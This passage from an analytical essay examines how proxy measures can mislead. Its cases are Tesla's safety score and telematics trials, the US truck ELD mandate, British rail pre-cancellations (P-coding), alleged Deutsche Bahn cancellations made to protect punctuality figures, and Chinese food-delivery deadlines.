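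On Tesla's scale, a score of 100 corresponds to one predicted collision in about three million miles, so the new rule treats all FSD miles as equal to the best manual driving. The higher score is justified if FSD is that safe. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety case for regulatory exemptions, reports 74 to 84 per cent fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. These figures come from the company that sells the software, and an emergency-braking activation is itself a proxy for a crash. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and if they prefer to use it on easy roads, its record will overstate its safety on other roads.

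### Effects of feedback on behaviour

Controlled trials offer much better evidence than the stories from 2021, though they tested ordinary telematics (recording driving with a phone or other device) rather than Tesla's score. Ebert and colleagues recruited US drivers through Facebook and Instagram and recorded their driving with a phone app. After a six-week baseline period, they randomly assigned 1,449 people to a control group or one of three groups that received weekly feedback. For 12 weeks, drivers in the feedback groups could earn up to $100 depending on their scores. One group saw all four scores each week, the second worked on an assigned weak point, and the third chose what to improve.

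| Measure during the 12 weeks | Control group | Feedback groups |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score out of 100 | 76.2 | 78.8 to 79.4 |
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 | 2.0 to 2.1 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.7 to 8.2 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 8.6 to 9.7 |
| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 3.6 to 3.8 |

The first four differences were statistically significant in all three feedback groups. The overall scores stayed higher for six weeks after the feedback and payments stopped, although by then only the assigned-goal group still had significantly fewer hard brakes. This suggests that drivers had changed their habits and were not simply gaming the score for money. But the stakes were much lower than in 2021, as drivers in the feedback groups earned on average only $2.67 more than they would have with the control group's scores.

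One of the trial's weekly text messages was also meant to prevent the worst response to a braking score, which is failing to brake hard enough to avoid a crash. It told drivers to slam on the brake if they needed to, and advised them to look ahead so that they would need to brake hard less often. Tesla gives similar advice about braking early.

The overall score rose, but phone use, one of the most dangerous behaviours it covered, did not improve. According to research the paper cites, the odds of a crash are 2 to 12 times higher while a driver holds a phone. The scoring scale is a likely reason for the lack of improvement. At the start, participants held a phone for 6.3 per cent of their driving time and got an average score of 93 for phone use, while they were speeding for 4.0 per cent of the time and got 71 for speeding. Only about a quarter of the people in the feedback groups said they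 had tried to improve their phone use.

An Australian trial had a similar result for harsh driving. The *NSW young drivers telematics trial* (2019) randomly assigned young drivers in New South Wales to a control group or to feedback from a dashboard display and an app. In the preliminary results, the feedback group had lower rates of harsh braking, turning and acceleration. SIRA's official report, *NSW Young Drivers Telematics Trial*, analysed more than 1.8 million kilometres of driving and found a positive effect on behaviour overall.

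### Effects on crashes

None of these behavioural results measures crashes, and the same gap affects the monitoring of truck drivers' hours. Crashes are too rare for most trials to detect a change in them. Participants in Ebert and colleagues' trial had averaged 0.4 crashes over the previous five years. At that rate, each group would have about seven crashes in 12 weeks, far too few to detect a reduction of a fifth.

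A much larger British trial, reported in *Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024), did count collisions. Researchers randomly assigned new drivers aged 17 to 24 to different safety programmes or to a control group. One programme was a telematics app that coached drivers and offered weekly treats and a monthly prize draw for safe scores. The analysis covered 2,234 people offered the app and 2,258 in the control group. In their first year, those offered the app reported 0.041 collisions per 1,000 miles and the control group reported 0.039, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Department for Transport published the reports in its *Driver 2020 evaluation* in November 2025.

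The trial shows that offering the app on these terms is unlikely to make a noticeable difference to young drivers as a whole. It does not show that such apps fail when people use them. Only 16 per cent of those offered the app engaged with it, according to Road Safety GB's *Research finds voluntary inventions unlikely to succeed at improving young/novice driver safety*. The reported rates and mileages work out to very roughly 500 collisions in each group. If the app prevented a fifth of its users' collisions, the group offered it would have had only about 16 fewer, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 30 between the groups.

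People who used the app reported driving less in the dark from the seventh month onwards, but they also described their driving as more inattentive, careless and risky than the control group did. Helman and Weekley caution that the app may simply have reminded users of their mistakes. The trial also relied on self-reported collisions and ran through the COVID-19 pandemic.

The evidence from insurance claims is more favourable but less certain. Ebert and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Jin and Vasserman, who found that customers drove much less riskily over their monitoring period and made more crash claims after it ended, which suggests that monitoring had prevented some crashes. Even after monitoring, these customers made fewer claims than people who had never enrolled, but safer drivers have more reason to enroll, so that comparison is weak evidence of the score's effect.

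A large enough randomised trial could settle the matter. At the British collision rate, detecting a 10 per cent reduction in collisions would require following roughly 7,000 drivers per group for a year if everyone offered the app used it, and about 280,000 per group if only 16 per cent did. Few research projects could recruit that many people, but a large insurer could run the smaller trial among its own customers and count their claims.

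## Compliance with truck drivers' hours rules and road safety

Since December 2017, US law has required most truck drivers to log their working time with a device connected to the engine. The rule was meant to reduce crashes caused by tired drivers, and the proxy was compliance with the legal limits on hours. Compliance rose quickly, but crashes did not noticeably fall, and inspectors recorded more speeding and other unsafe driving at the small firms that the change affected most. Unlike the insurance apps, these devices were compulsory, so researchers could look for an effect in the crash records of the whole industry.

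### Hours as a stand-in for fatigue

The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) sets out the limits that applied when the mandate began. After 10 consecutive hours off duty, a truck driver could drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty, including breaks. Most drivers also needed a half-hour break to keep driving beyond the eighth hour, and had to stop driving after 60 hours on duty in seven days or 70 in eight. Thirty-four consecutive hours off duty reset the weekly count.

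These limits are themselves a proxy for fatigue, because there is no roadside test for it like the breath test for alcohol. By one estimate, up to 20 per cent of large truck and bus crashes involve a tired driver, but a National Academies panel found too little information for a reliable figure. Fatigue also depends on the time of day and on how much a driver has slept in the past few days. A driver can take the required ten hours off duty and still not sleep enough. In June 2014, a truck driver drove his own car for 12 hours from Georgia to Delaware before his shift, then ran into a stationary limousine bus in New Jersey, killing a passenger.

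In 2011 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, tried to tie the rule more closely to the causes of fatigue. It required the 34-hour rest to include two periods from 1 to 5 am, when the body most needs sleep. Parts of the industry objected that this made schedules less flexible, and in 2014 Congress suspended the change until a study could show improvements in safety, fatigue, health and work schedules. The study did not show improvements in all four, so the older version returned.

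### From paper logs to engine data

For decades, drivers wrote down their own hours, and entries were so easy to falsify that some people called the logbook a "comic book". In surveys, 40 to 75 per cent of drivers admitted breaking the rules, depending on what counted as a violation. Roadside inspections from 2004 to 2009 found violations serious enough to take a driver off the road in only 4 or 5 per cent of cases. These figures are not directly comparable, since an inspection covers only a driver's recent days, but many violations clearly did not appear in the paper logs.

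In 2012 Congress ordered the switch to electronic logging devices (ELDs), which record driving time automatically and send it to inspectors on request. The mandate took effect on 18 December 2017 and did not change the limits on hours. From 1 April 2018, inspectors could also order drivers without a device off the road, as Safety+Health's *Study questions whether FMCSA's ELD mandate for truckers 'has improved safety'* reported.

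FMCSA forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It expected better compliance to reduce crashes by reducing tired driving. This follows only if drivers change nothing else about how they drive.

### A delivery that no longer fits the day

Suppose a hypothetical driver earns 60 cents a mile and sets off at 6 am, which starts her 14-hour clock. She reaches a warehouse 30 miles away at 6:30 and expects to leave with her load at 8. She then has 570 miles to drive. At an average of 60 mph with a half-hour break, she would arrive at 6 pm.

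The warehouse doesn't finish loading until 11 am. At the same pace she would now arrive at 9 pm, an hour after the law requires her to stop driving, although she would have driven for only 10 of her permitted 11 hours. With a paper log, she could make the day look legal by writing that she had set off at 7 am, but an ELD would show that the truck was moving at 6 am.

The driver can stop at 8 pm, 60 miles short, and deliver the load after a ten-hour rest. She would lose $36 in pay for the day and perhaps her next load. Or she can cover the 570 miles in the eight and a half hours of driving time she has left, but she would have to average 67 mph. She would have to drive considerably faster than that on open road, because traffic and junctions would slow her down.

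If the driver had broken the hours rule, she would have driven one extra hour at the end of a long day. Speeding to comply with the rule adds some danger to the whole trip, so it may be riskier than breaking the rule.

Drivers typically earn nothing for such waits. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the delays cost the average driver $1,300 to $1,500 a year. They may also raise the risk of a crash, because waiting and helping to load are tiring and because drivers speed to make up the lost miles.

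### Violations, unsafe driving and crashes after the mandate

In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) looked for this kind of response, which criminologists call offence displacement. When monitoring makes one offence harder to hide, people may commit more of another that the monitoring doesn't cover. According to a summary by the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop works, the study used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to 1 September 2018.

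The study compares the change at small carriers with the change at eight large carriers that had installed recorders years earlier, so anything that affected all trucks equally, such as a hard winter, should cancel out. The table shows results from the study's 2019 version, which the three researchers described in *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* in MH&L News. The violation rates for large carriers come from *Recent study finds ELD mandate had no significant impact on crash rates* in FreightWaves.

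| Measure | Independent owner-operators | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections finding an intentional hours violation, before the mandate | 10.6% | 0.85% |
| The same, December 2017 to March 2018 | 8.0% | 0.89% |
| The same, from April 2018 | 6.0% | 0.75% |
| Unsafe-driving violations per week, 2018 against 2017 | Up 43.4% | Up 6.5% |
| Crashes per week, 2018 against 2017 | Up 11.6% | Slightly down, not statistically significant |

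Firms with two to six trucks had an increase in crashes similar to that of owner-operators, and 18.6 per cent more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes.

The increase in unsafe driving is too large to be chance. Owner-operators' unsafe driving violations rose from 248 a week to 356, or from about 8,700 to 12,500 over the 35 weeks compared in each year. Relative to large carriers, that is an increase of about 35 per cent. The University of Arkansas summary of the published study puts the increase at 26 per cent for firms with a single truck and reports a 43 per cent fall in their hours violations.

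The crash result is less certain, and accounts of it differ. The abstracts of the earlier version, *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2019), and the published version make almost the same claim, that crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large carriers and may have risen. FreightWaves reported the 2019 result as no significant effect on crash counts. The University of Arkansas press release, *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, went further, with Balthrop saying that unsafe driving had likely caused an increase in accidents. The abstracts' more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

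### Other explanations for the figures

The raw crash figures are counts, so they depend on how far people drove. If small carriers had driven 12 per cent more miles in 2018, they would probably have had about 12 per cent more crashes without any change in how they drove.

Scott and colleagues' conclusion held after they adjusted for inspections, the number of registered carriers and a national index of freight volume. But a national index would not show work moving from large firms to small ones. The University of Arkansas's *Has the ELD Mandate Affected Trucking Prices* describes how carriers used to drive more when freight prices were high, so their mileage could rise faster than the market's. The mandate pushed mileage down by making long days harder to hide. Without mileage for each firm, it is hard to say whether the crash figures overstate or understate the change in risk.

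Unsafe driving enters the data only when an officer records it. If officers stopped more small trucks in 2018 to check for the new devices, they would have caught more speeding too. The adjustment for inspections corrects for some of this, but not for a change in which trucks officers chose to stop.

The compliance figures have a similar weakness. An intentional violation could be driving too many hours, falsifying a log or not keeping one. An automatic logging device can reduce false and missing logs without drivers getting more rest. But paper logs hid many overlong days that a device would reveal, so the true fall in such days may be larger than the recorded one.

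The large carriers are also an imperfect comparison. They rarely broke the hours rules even before the mandate, and many can leave spare trailers with customers to be loaded in advance, so their drivers wait less. If warehouses were slower in 2018, small carriers would have felt more pressure to speed even without the mandate. The data start less than a year before the mandate, so they provide little evidence on whether the two groups had been following the same trend.

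The forecast benefit was also small compared with the total number of crashes. FMCSA expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes a year, or 35 a week, which is about 2 per cent of the pre-mandate average of 1,717 a week reported by FreightWaves. That average rose to 1,912 during the first, mostly winter phase of enforcement and fell to 1,703 in the second. A reduction of 35 a week could easily go unnoticed amid changes of about 200. Still, most of the benefit should have come from small carriers, where hours violations fell most, and their crashes increased.

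Any faster driving caused by the mandate could outweigh the safety benefit of reduced fatigue. According to the University of Arkansas summary, research has found a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger one between unsafe driving and fatal crashes.

### Later evidence

Drivers may also respond to roadside checks in ways that reduce their benefit. Liang (2023), in *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?*, found that a truck's accident rate rises sharply immediately after an inspection. Drivers may be making up for lost time, or they may take less care because they don't expect another inspection soon. Neither explanation involves ELDs, so the finding supports the general idea of compensating behaviour more than the specific claim about the devices.

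FreightWaves reported in *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* that the US government could not confirm whether the mandate had made the roads safer.

### The earlier study of voluntary recorders

An appeals court struck down a previous recorder rule in 2011, mainly because FMCSA had not dealt with the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. The court also noted that the agency had not estimated the safety benefits of recorders already in use. FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014) supplied a favourable estimate.

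Researchers at Virginia Tech collected records from 11 carriers for 2008 to 2012, covering 82,943 crashes and 15.6 billion miles. Trucks with recorders had 53 per cent fewer driving-related hours violations and 11.7 per cent fewer crashes per mile than trucks without them. The researchers knew each truck's mileage and adjusted for carrier, year, route type and other safety equipment.

However, the carriers had chosen which trucks got a recorder. The researchers excluded a twelfth carrier because it had targeted new drivers, who might well crash more often for other reasons. A less obvious way of choosing trucks, such as fitting recorders to the newest ones first, could have affected the results from the other 11.

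The results also don't look much like the effect of better rest. Rested drivers should mainly avoid crashes that would have been their fault, but crashes that the carriers judged preventable were only 5.1 per cent lower. The reduction was larger for all crashes combined, which at some carriers included scrapes in parking lots. The study found no statistically significant difference in fatigue-related crashes or in those serious enough for federal records. FMCSA's report attributes this to the small number of such crashes, which is plausible, but it leaves the mandate's main purpose untested.

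Both studies may be right about the firms they covered. The 2014 sample leaned towards large carriers, which can more easily rearrange schedules to fit the legal limits. A carrier that installs recorders voluntarily has probably decided it can operate within those limits. An owner-operator who had relied on a false log had to make up the lost miles some other way or accept a lower income.

### Reducing the pressure to speed

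Scott and colleagues advise managers to watch for drivers who accumulate unsafe-driving violations, which would put some pressure on drivers over behaviour that the devices do not monitor. In MH&L News, they also suggest more flexible hours rules to reduce the effect of warehouse delays. By March 2020, FMCSA had proposed changes that the Congressional Research Service calls relatively minor, intended to increase safety while giving drivers flexibility.

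Flexible limits can let drivers work when they are more tired. If the driver in the invented example could pause her clock for the three extra hours at the warehouse, she could arrive at 9 pm without speeding. But she would be driving 15 hours after she set off, perhaps having helped to load the truck, and the 14-hour limit exists to prevent such long days. Paying her for the wait would make it easier for her to stop at 8 pm, though the customer would still get the load a day late.

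## Train punctuality figures and cancelled services

Passengers want to arrive when they planned to, and railways measure this by the percentage of trains that run on time and the percentage cancelled. Both figures depend on which trains are counted in the total, and some railways' rules leave out whole trains. If a withdrawn train is left out, the figures can improve even though its passengers arrive late or not at all.

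### Thresholds and denominators

A train counts as late only beyond a threshold, which varies between countries. The threshold is 3 minutes in Denmark, just under 6 in Germany and 20 in Romania, according to a survey of European rail agencies in *CP7 passenger train performance reset* (2024), by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). ORR publishes several measures of its own, which it defines in its *Passenger rail performance quality and methodology report* (2024).

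| Measure | What it counts | Late from | A train cancelled on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to 3 | Recorded stops at stations | 3 minutes | Its missed stops drop out |
| Public Performance Measure (PPM) | Trains, timed at their last station | 5 minutes, or 10 for long-distance trains | Counts as a failure |
| Cancellations score | Trains | No limit | Counts as 1, or as ½ for a part cancellation |

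A part cancellation is a train that ran at least half its distance but not all of it, or that skipped a stop.

Thresholds can affect how staff treat a train. Under PPM, a train that is 12 minutes late has already failed, so another half-hour of delay does not change the score. The industry therefore also counted trains more than 30 minutes late, which gave controllers a reason to keep limiting the delay to late trains. Some respondents to ORR's consultation saw a similar risk in its one-minute punctuality target. ORR chose a three-minute target for England and Wales from April 2026, and 89 per cent of passengers in its research found that standard acceptable. Analysts can test for trains clustered just inside a threshold, as they can for airline delays.

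The denominator can also change unintentionally. Britain's railway began recording many more station stops in 2018–19, and ORR found that this partly explained an apparent improvement in punctuality.

### Trains removed before 10 pm

All these British measures compare trains with the "plan of the day", the timetable that each operator and Network Rail, which runs the tracks, confirm at 10 pm the day before. If an operator removes a train before then, it counts as neither late nor cancelled, because it isn't in the plan. This is called P-coding, because staff mark these trains with a code that begins with P.

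The rule was meant for storms and damaged track, when an operator replaces the whole timetable and it makes sense to judge trains against the replacement. But it covered trains cancelled for any reason. Feras Alshaker, ORR's director of planning and performance, wrote to Network Rail that operators had increasingly used it over the previous year to remove individual trains for which they had no crew or no suitable rolling stock (*Resource Availability Shortage “P*-Coded” Pre-Cancellations*, 2023).

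Suppose an operator plans 1,000 trains, removes 180 the evening before and cancels another 60 on the day. The official cancellation rate is

60 / 820 = 7.3%

An adjusted rate adds the 180 trains to both the cancellations and the total:

(60 + 180) / (820 + 180) = 24%

The official rate understates cancellations because the 180 trains are missing from the numerator. Leaving them out of the denominator as well makes the rate slightly worse, since 60 out of 1,000 would be only 6 per cent. If the operator had cancelled the same 180 trains at 10.30 pm, the official rate would have been 24 per cent.

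### TransPennine Express

In January 2023 ORR told operators to report the trains they had removed for lack of staff or rolling stock. ORR published the first results in February in its *Passenger rail performance* (2023). TransPennine Express, which runs trains across northern England and into Scotland, reported the largest numbers.

| Period ending | Trains removed in full | Trains removed in part | Official score | Adjusted score |
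|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2023 | 1,048 | 312 | 8.9% | 23.7% |
| 4 March 2023 | 1,093 | 532 | 7.2% | 23.8% |
| 31 March 2023 | 583 | 388 | 5.7% | 16.9% |

The second row combines train numbers from ORR (2023) with scores from The Railway Magazine's *TransPennine Express cancelled equivalent of nearly one in four trains in a month*. The third row comes from the March edition of ORR's *Passenger rail performance* (2023).

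The figures for the first period imply a timetable of about 7,500 trains. TransPennine removed the equivalent of about 1,200 of them in advance and cancelled about 575 on the day, so the official score left out two-thirds of its cancellations. In the next period the official score improved by 1.7 points, but the adjusted score did not improve.

The effect on national figures was small because few operators did this on a large scale. In the first period, ORR's adjustment raised the score for England and Wales from 3.5 to 3.8 per cent. In the second, it raised the national score by 0.4 percentage points to 3.3 per cent. The adjustment could change a small operator's score much more. Grand Central's rose from 5.9 to 15.8 per cent because of 56 trains.

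TransPennine lost its contract in May 2023 after cancelling about one in six services in March, according to City AM's *British rail not on the right track, regulator warns*. That matches the adjusted score for March, whereas the official score was only about one in 18.

### Early notice and flattering figures

The Railway Magazine reported that TransPennine was short of drivers, partly because they had stopped volunteering for paid overtime. A reader's comment below RAIL's *More than 1,000 unreported cancellations by TPE in a month* (2023) quotes a company spokesperson blaming "high levels of sickness and a training backlog".

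An operator that knows in the evening it will have no driver the next morning should tell passengers straight away. It can also book buses, brief station staff and rearrange crews so that other trains run on time. Alshaker acknowledged in ORR's *Regulator tells rail industry to ensure cancellation statistics match the passenger experience* (2023) that operators had used the practice to give passengers early notice.

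However, P-coding was a poor way to give that notice. RAIL explained that station displays left these trains out instead of showing them as cancelled. A passenger could go to bed expecting to catch a train that had disappeared from the timetable by morning. Removing the train could also affect a passenger's right to compensation. Some operators avoided both problems, but they might have to do so by hand.

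This does not prove that TransPennine wanted to make its figures look better. Suppose two operators each have no driver for the 7.15. One removes the train at 9 pm the night before to warn passengers, and the other does so to protect its score. Their records look the same, and both scores improve. A third operator looks for a driver overnight, fails to find one, and cancels at 6 am, which gives it a worse score. The train does not run in any of the three cases, so the difference in scores is a causal failure whatever the motive. It is also an adversarial failure only if an operator chose the timing to protect its score.

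Other operators' practices provide some indirect evidence. *Late notice pre-cancellations* (Helfet, 2024) reports that by mid-2024 many were removing trains early and then recoding them so that they still counted as cancelled. An operator could therefore give early notice without improving its score. But private profit cannot explain all of the P-coding. *Government-run train operators defy ORR instruction on pre-cancellations* (Clark, 2023) reports that four of the five major operators that did it in May 2023 were government-run. Managers of government-run operators have targets too, so concern for the figures could still have been a motive.

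### What the regulator changed

In January 2023, ORR told operators to stop P-coding trains that lacked staff or rolling stock. It wanted them to announce cancellations early, keep the trains visible to passengers and count them in the official statistics, rather than go back to cancelling everything on the day. Alshaker asked Network Rail for a plan by 10 March.

More than a year later, the industry still had no common method. Steve Helfet, ORR's deputy director for railway operations, found that some operators left these trains out of the official figures, while others cut trains earlier, during planning, if they expected a crew shortage. Some never cancelled in advance. ORR had thought it was only clarifying an existing definition, but Network Rail and others read that definition differently. They argued that a train cancelled before 10 pm was not part of the planned service, even if the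 public had seen it advertised as cancelled.

The official measure still leaves these trains out. ORR's *Passenger rail performance* (2026) also reports the adjusted measure, and both were 3.2 per cent for January to March 2026. In the four weeks to 3 February 2024, the official figure was 3.3 per cent and the adjusted figure was 3.6 per cent, according to ORR's *Passenger rail performance* (2024). By then TransPennine had cut its full removals to 64, while Northern Trains reported 683. Official cancellations rose to 4.1 per cent in April to June 2026, according to the September edition of ORR's *Passenger rail performance* (2026).

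The gap has therefore almost closed nationally, but only for trains that operators report removing because of a shortage of staff or rolling stock. The adjusted measure leaves out trains removed because of severe weather or long-lasting track damage. When ORR began collecting the data, operators recorded removals by hand, with no verified method. Strikes have a similar effect on the official score, which on strike days counts only cancellations from the reduced timetable (ORR, 2024).

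The passenger watchdog Transport Focus proposed a stricter measure in *Late notice pre-cancellations* (2024). It would count every train in the long-term timetable that is missing from the plan of the day, no matter how early or why the operator removed it. The only exceptions would be bank holidays and engineering work announced well in advance. Transport Focus argued that unless the industry counts the trains it loses to flood risk, it cannot make the case for spending money on the problem.

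This would close the 10 pm loophole, but an operator could still lower its cancellation rate by putting fewer trains in the long-term timetable. Transport Focus expected the industry would need a way to prevent inappropriate short-term changes to that timetable.

### The allegations against Deutsche Bahn

In September 2025 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that the state-owned railway company Deutsche Bahn was cancelling long-distance trains to improve its punctuality figures. Deutsche Bahn leaves cancelled trains out of its punctuality rate. If 60 trains in 100 are on time and staff cancel five of the late ones, the rate rises to 60/95, or 63 per cent.

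Logan's *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats* describes a Der Spiegel report that cited internal memoranda and staff group chats. Deutsche Bahn cancelled ICE 616, an express from Munich to Hamburg, on 16 September and gave a short-notice staff shortage as the reason, but the magazine said the chats showed the real reason was punctuality. It also reported that a delayed express ended its passenger service at Cologne on 11 September in a similar case. Staff told the magazine that both trains continued to their destinations empty. NPR's *Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst* adds that upper management allegedly approved such cancellations.

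Deutsche Bahn denied that it generally cancelled late but serviceable trains to improve its statistics. It acknowledged that it sometimes ended services early when this made sense, and that it had used its discretion in both of these cases because passengers had other trains. It said it also had to limit delays to other services. In a written statement to NPR, the company denied embellishing its data and said the report relied on dispatchers' chat messages, not on the data behind the statistics.

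That last reply doesn't address the main point of the allegation. Nobody would have to falsify data, because a cancelled train drops out of the punctuality rate automatically. How to judge the two cases depends on why staff cancelled the trains. The empty runs show that the trains could still move, but they don't establish the motive. A train that skips its passenger stops can make up time and be in place for its next service, which helps later passengers and also improves the figures. The mismatch between the chats and the public explanation for ICE 616 is more damaging to the company, if Der Spiegel reported it correctly.

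Neither account gives the number of trains Deutsche Bahn cancelled in this way. At a punctuality rate of about 60 per cent, cancelling late trains equal to 1.6 per cent of all trains would raise the rate by about one percentage point.

Any such gain was small next to the overall decline. Punctuality fell from 74.4 per cent in 2015 to 62.5 per cent in 2024 and 60.1 per cent in 2025, according to a newspaper report cited in Daily Sabah's *German railway punctuality deteriorated further in 2025* (2026). The main reasons given were construction sites and overloaded hubs. Over Christmas, when most construction paused, the rate was just above 75 per cent. Chief executive Evelyn Palla promised at least 60 per cent for 2026, and the government wants 70 per cent by the end of 2029.

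### Measuring passengers' delays

Counting total delay minutes still leaves an incentive to cancel trains, because a cancelled train adds no further delay. Respondents raised this when ORR decided to make Network Rail's delay minutes one of its main targets. ORR replied that it would judge the company on punctuality, delay and cancellations together.

ORR also publishes Average Passenger Lateness, which estimates how late passengers get off the train on average. It uses ticket sales to estimate how many people leave each train at the main stations, then weights the delay at each station by that number. If a train misses a stop, passengers for that stop count as late by one and a half times the interval between trains, or 45 minutes on a half-hourly route.

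Suppose a route has 100 trains with equal numbers of passengers. Eighty trains are on time and the other 20 are each 20 minutes late. Five of the late trains are late every day, so the operator could identify them the evening before.

| Measure | All trains run | Five late trains cancelled on the day | The same five removed before 10 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, leaving out cancelled trains | 80% | 84% | 84% |
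| On time, counting cancelled trains as failures | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| Official cancellations | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Average Passenger Lateness | 4.0 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Average delay if each missing train costs its passengers 45 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 5.3 minutes |

Average Passenger Lateness gets worse when the operator cancels the five trains on the day, as it should. But this measure also covers only trains in the 10 pm timetable, so the operator gets a better figure by removing the five trains the evening before than by running them.

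Another new British measure counts cancelled station stops instead of cancelled trains. At present, a train that runs its whole route but skips eight of its ten stops counts as half a cancellation, and so does one that skips a single stop. Under the new measure, the first train adds eight cancelled stops and the second adds one. But it counts a stop used by three people the same as one used by 300.

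Measures of lateness also do not reflect conditions on board. An NPR reporter travelled from Munich to Berlin on a train carrying twice as many passengers as it was built for, after Deutsche Bahn had cancelled another express at the last minute. Half of them stood for more than four hours.

Average Passenger Lateness also leaves out the time passengers lose by missing connections. Suppose a passenger's first train is 6 minutes late and she misses an hourly connection. She arrives an hour late, but the measure records 6 minutes for the first train and nothing for the second if it is on time. If the second train had waited 6 minutes for her, she would have lost only 6 minutes, but everyone else on that train would have been late and the average might have been worse. Scotland's main performance measure reduces the penalty for waiting by leaving out delays to trains that waited for passengers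 from late trains or ferries.

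## Delivery deadlines and warehouse work pace

The goal of food delivery in China is to bring orders promptly without anyone getting hurt, and the proxy is punctuality against a deadline that the delivery platform sets. Unlike a railway, which can take a late train out of its punctuality figures, a courier has to deliver every order he accepts, so he makes up lost time on an electric bike in city traffic. Amazon's US warehouses raise a similar question, because the company tracks how many items each worker handles per hour and a Senate committee has blamed that pace for injuries.

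### How a platform sets a deadline

When a customer orders, the platform uses earlier orders to predict how long the restaurant, the ride and the search for the right door will take. It turns the prediction into a deadline and shows the rider a countdown. According to Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), some riders respond by speeding or running red lights. For years, late riders also paid a fine, while running a red light usually had no consequences unless the police saw it or there was a collision.

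Riders are optimising for speed. Engineers train the prediction models to match the times riders actually achieve, not to shorten deadlines. Even a very accurate model can produce dangerous deadlines if riders achieved those times by breaking the law.

### How fast riding could shorten the next deadline

Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes at legal speeds, and each month the platform sets the deadline at the previous month's average. Trip times vary, so a rider who aims for exactly 30 minutes will be late about half the time. To avoid being late, riders aim to finish 10 per cent early, and they save the time by running red lights.

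| Month | Deadline | Riders' average time | How late a law-abiding rider arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 27 minutes | On time |
| 2 | 27 minutes | 24.3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 24.3 minutes | 21.9 minutes | 5.7 minutes |

The platform's data show faster deliveries each month, but they don't show whether a rider took a shortcut or ran a red light. Riders who obey traffic laws may also quit after enough fines for lateness, which would leave a larger share of fast trips in the data.

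The deadline keeps getting shorter only if riders beat it and the platform adds no slack. If riders only just met the deadline, it would stay the same. It would also stop shrinking if the platform added three minutes to the 27-minute average, which would return the deadline to 30 minutes.

### Whether deadlines really shrank this way

The main evidence is an investigation that the Chinese magazine Renwu published in September 2020, based on dozens of interviews with riders, company employees and academics. It found that unrealistic time limits pushed riders to speed and run red lights, and that the apps sometimes routed them against traffic or through walls, according to *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022). *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers* (Li, 2025) recalls that the investigation also described algorithms that kept shortening delivery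 times. A Shanghai traffic police officer told Li that deadlines and pay assessments had led riders to break traffic rules.

This is good evidence that deadlines were tight and that riders broke rules to meet them, but much weaker evidence for the loop, because deadlines can shrink for other reasons. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, held almost 98 per cent of the market in 2022 and competed fiercely on speed, so managers may have ordered shorter deadlines. Better routes could also have shortened some trips without any rule-breaking. Identifying the loop would require the deadlines for the same trips over several years, along with the riding times used in each new prediction. The platforms hold those records, and neither Sheehan and Du nor Li cites any analysis of them.

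The companies responded to the article within a day. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of flexible time, and Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer. Critics said Ele.me's option shifted the burden onto customers. In July 2021, seven government bodies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" for deadlines and to adopt a moderate one. Meituan later said in a public filing that it shows the longest of four estimated delivery times. If riders' deadlines follow the same estimate, riders would have extra time, which can stop the loop.

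### From fines to points

Meituan dropped late fines for its dedicated riders in 2022, according to City News Service's *Delivery Fines End at Meituan and Taobao, but Points Still Pressure Riders*. In December 2024, Meituan began testing a points system for crowdsourced riders in Quanzhou. TechNode reported that the company had pledged to replace fines with points for all riders by the end of 2025, and that 80 cities had already made the change. Ele.me, now called Taobao Flash Shopping or Taobao Instant Commerce in English, introduced a similar service score in 2025. Ji (2026), in *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed*, dates the removal of late penalties to early 2026. China's trade union federation has since said that both platforms abolished the fines completely.

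Lateness can still cost a rider money. Taobao riders told City News Service that a lower score brings them longer trips and less desirable orders. Meituan riders who are repeatedly late and fall below a set score must take training or temporarily stop receiving orders. The proxy is the same as before, but the penalty is less direct. A points system probably reduces the pressure of any single late order, since one late delivery no longer costs the rider money immediately.

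### Stopping the clock at red lights

In July 2026 Suzhou became the first Chinese city to exclude red-light waits from delivery times, according to Kira's *Suzhou adjusts delivery times to encourage safer riding* (2026). On 13 August Meituan, Taobao Flash Shopping and JD Food Delivery announced the same plan for Beijing. According to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026), Meituan's platform combines live signal data from the traffic authorities with the rider's position, direction and route, and extends the deadline by the length of the wait. Meituan expected to cover more than a million riders by the end of 2026.

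Before the change, a rider who waited 90 seconds at a red light had 90 seconds less to finish the delivery. Waiting no longer uses up delivery time, so the deadline no longer gives riders a reason to run the light, but their pay still does. AWP's *Peking stoppt für Essenslieferanten an roten Ampeln die Uhr*, a Swiss news agency report, notes that many riders' earnings depend heavily on how many orders they complete. A rider who saves ten minutes an hour by running red lights can still fit in more deliveries.

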